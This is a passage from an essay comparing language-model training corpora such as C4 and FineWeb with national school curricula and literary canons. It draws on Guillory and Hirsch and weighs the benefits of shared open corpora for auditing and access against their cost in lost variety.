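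The order of the material matters less for models than for pupils. A mathematics curriculum puts fractions before algebra because pupils need fractions to understand algebra. Developers generally shuffle the documents within a stage, so a model may see a page of algebra before its first page about fractions. Michaelov and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the order in which models learn comes from the training method. Developers do put selected material into later stages, such as midtraining, but each developer chooses that order, and it isn't part of the corpus. Whether a shared order would make models more alike is an open question.

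Benchmarks are the closest match to examinations, since developers use them to compare models much as universities use exam results to compare applicants. In China, the authorities decided what to teach and adjusted the gaokao to fit. Dataset makers often start with the benchmarks instead, and keep the filters that raise models' scores on them.

Chen and colleagues found an effect only in the pupils who generally studied textbooks harder, and pupils can ignore a chapter that won't be in the exam. But pretraining itself tests the model on every token, so even a page that is irrelevant to every benchmark affects the model a little. A model can therefore learn political opinions without a benchmark for them.

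Revisions to a curriculum and to a corpus reach learners in similar ways. Chinese pupils who had started high school under the old curriculum finished it with the old books, and a model trained on an old version of a corpus doesn't change when a new one is published. In Taiwan, people taught from the old books later caught up as society around them changed. A finished model won't catch up by itself, but its developer can train it further or let it look things up. People also carry their schooling for life, whereas developers replace models within a few years, though they may train new ones on the same old text.

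How well early influences survive later ones is harder to compare. The effect that Arold found lasted into adulthood, while the difference that Chen and colleagues measured had disappeared by about age 30. For models, strong one-sided post-training can reverse a preference from pretraining, but Olmo 3's pattern of political stances barely changed during post-training. The outcome probably depends on the topic and on how much of the post-training data is about it.

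In some respects, post-training is more like a curriculum than pretraining is. The company that makes an assistant decides how it should behave, chooses examples of that behavior, and tests whether the model has learned it. A Chinese textbook committee also worked from explicit aims, whereas the people who wrote the pages in Common Crawl shared no aim. But a company's choices affect only its own models, unless other companies choose similar aims or buy the same examples.

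### A canon formed by convenience

In *Cultural Capital* (1993), the literary scholar John Guillory argues that a canon forms through schools and universities, which pass on particular works in their syllabuses, rather than through critics agreeing on the best books. He argues that debates about which groups a canon represents overlook this process. Schools and universities also give people access to reading and writing, which is a kind of *cultural capital*, knowledge that brings social advantages as money does.

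Guillory discusses Stanford University's course on Western culture, whose reading list was disputed in the 1980s. In a passage quoted by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2015), he describes works as "preserved, disseminated, taught" by such institutions, so that readers first meet them as canonical. For example, a student who opens the *Iliad* already knows it is a great book because it is on the syllabus.

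Open corpora depend on steps similar to those behind a national curriculum. Common Crawl preserves web pages, groups such as Hugging Face and the Allen Institute select and distribute them, and developers train models on the result. To a new developer, C4 and FineWeb are already standard datasets, with published test scores and lists of models that used them, so choosing one needs little justification compared with choosing a less familiar corpus.

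Guillory also doubts how much unity a syllabus creates. In a passage quoted on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2013), he says that schools project "an imaginary cultural unity" that never matches the nation's actual culture. The term "web text" can be similarly misleading. A model trained on C4 has learned from a small and uneven selection of pages, although the name "Common Crawl" might suggest it has learned from everybody.

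We can use the history of these corpora to test whether "canon of convenience" describes them better than "curriculum" does. A curriculum changes when an authority revises it. We would expect developers to leave a canon of convenience when something better becomes easy to use, or when the usual choice becomes risky. Both have happened. Developers moved from C4 and The Pile toward FineWeb and DCLM without anyone telling them to, and legal risk led to Common Pile. Even Apertus, the Swiss national model, was trained on the popular corpora. This would be surprising if an authority prescribed the texts, but it makes sense if developers mostly use what is available and works well.

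Guillory is concerned with how schools distribute advantages between social classes, which "convenience" does not fully capture. A language model gains no social standing from its training data. The analogy works better for developers, who can publish and compare their results more easily if they use a familiar corpus. Literary canons also consist of works that people read closely and argue about, while almost nobody has read more than a tiny part of FineWeb, and most of its pages were included without anyone deciding that they were good.

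A canon is the better comparison for who decides what is included and whether anyone has to use it, while a curriculum is more useful for coverage, tests and revisions. Neither is a basis for predicting how alike the resulting models will be, because people can study the same canon or curriculum and still disagree about almost everything in it.

### The case for common content

The American literary scholar E. D. Hirsch made the best-known case for shared content in his book *Cultural Literacy* (1987). Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. A reader who has never heard of Scrooge won't understand "My landlord is a bit of a Scrooge", even if she can pronounce every word. Hirsch therefore argued that schools should teach a common body of knowledge, especially to help children who are unlikely to learn it at home.

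A language model, like a student, needs background knowledge to interpret what people say. If a user mentions Scrooge, the model has to connect the name with miserliness, and it can do this only if its training text mentioned him often enough. Broad public datasets help small developers give their models this background.

However, Hirsch's argument requires a model to share knowledge with its users, which it can do without sharing a corpus with other models. One model could learn about Scrooge from Dickens and another from newspaper columns, and both would understand a user's complaint that someone is a Scrooge. The argument also depends on which community the model serves. C4's pages came mostly from servers in the United States, so a model trained on it may recognize an American baseball metaphor more reliably than a Nigerian proverb.

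Common schooling can also make access more equal. A publication of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes work by Benavot and Resnik on Latin America, where governments had created centralized schools partly to end severe social segregation. After leaders promoted decentralization in the 1980s, private schools grew and pupils again became more divided by class. Open corpora could prevent a similar division among developers. Without them, only companies that could afford their own crawlers and licenses could train competitive models. The comparison is loose, but projects such as SmolLM3 and Apertus did benefit from open corpora, since they relied heavily on text that others had already cleaned.

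Outsiders can also find faults in public corpora. Dodge and colleagues were able to audit C4's blocklist because they could rebuild the dataset, and their audit influenced DeepMind's choice of filter. The researchers who traced "vegetative electron microscopy" did not have that kind of access to closed models' data.

If many developers use one corpus, a single correction to it can also help all their future models. In the earlier example, there are five models, and any corpus has a 2% chance of containing a given falsehood. Suppose auditors have time to search only one corpus before training, and they find and remove the falsehood 80% of the time if it is there.

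| | Five separate corpora | One shared corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of affected models, no audit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected number after auditing one corpus | 0.084 | 0.02 |
| Chance that all five are affected after the audit | Less than one in a billion | 0.4% |

Sharing makes the audit much more effective, because the auditors don't have to leave four corpora unchecked. But if they miss the falsehood, every model learns it. The advantage also depends on auditors looking for the right thing. They are more likely to notice a garbled phrase than to notice that a filter removed pages.

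The main drawback of common content is the loss of variety. There is good evidence of this loss in the corpora themselves, since audits have shown what filters remove. Assistants' narrow range of values is weaker evidence against shared corpora, because Wu and colleagues' work on book reviews suggests that much of the narrowing happens after pretraining. More varied corpora might therefore do little to make assistants' answers more varied unless post-training changed too.

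The benefits and costs also come from different properties of a corpus. Outsiders can inspect a corpus because it is public, no matter how many developers use it. Ten different public corpora would offer more variety, though each would probably get less scrutiny than one that everyone used. If closed developers apply similar filters to similar crawls, their models may have the same gaps as open ones, but nobody outside the companies can check the data for them.
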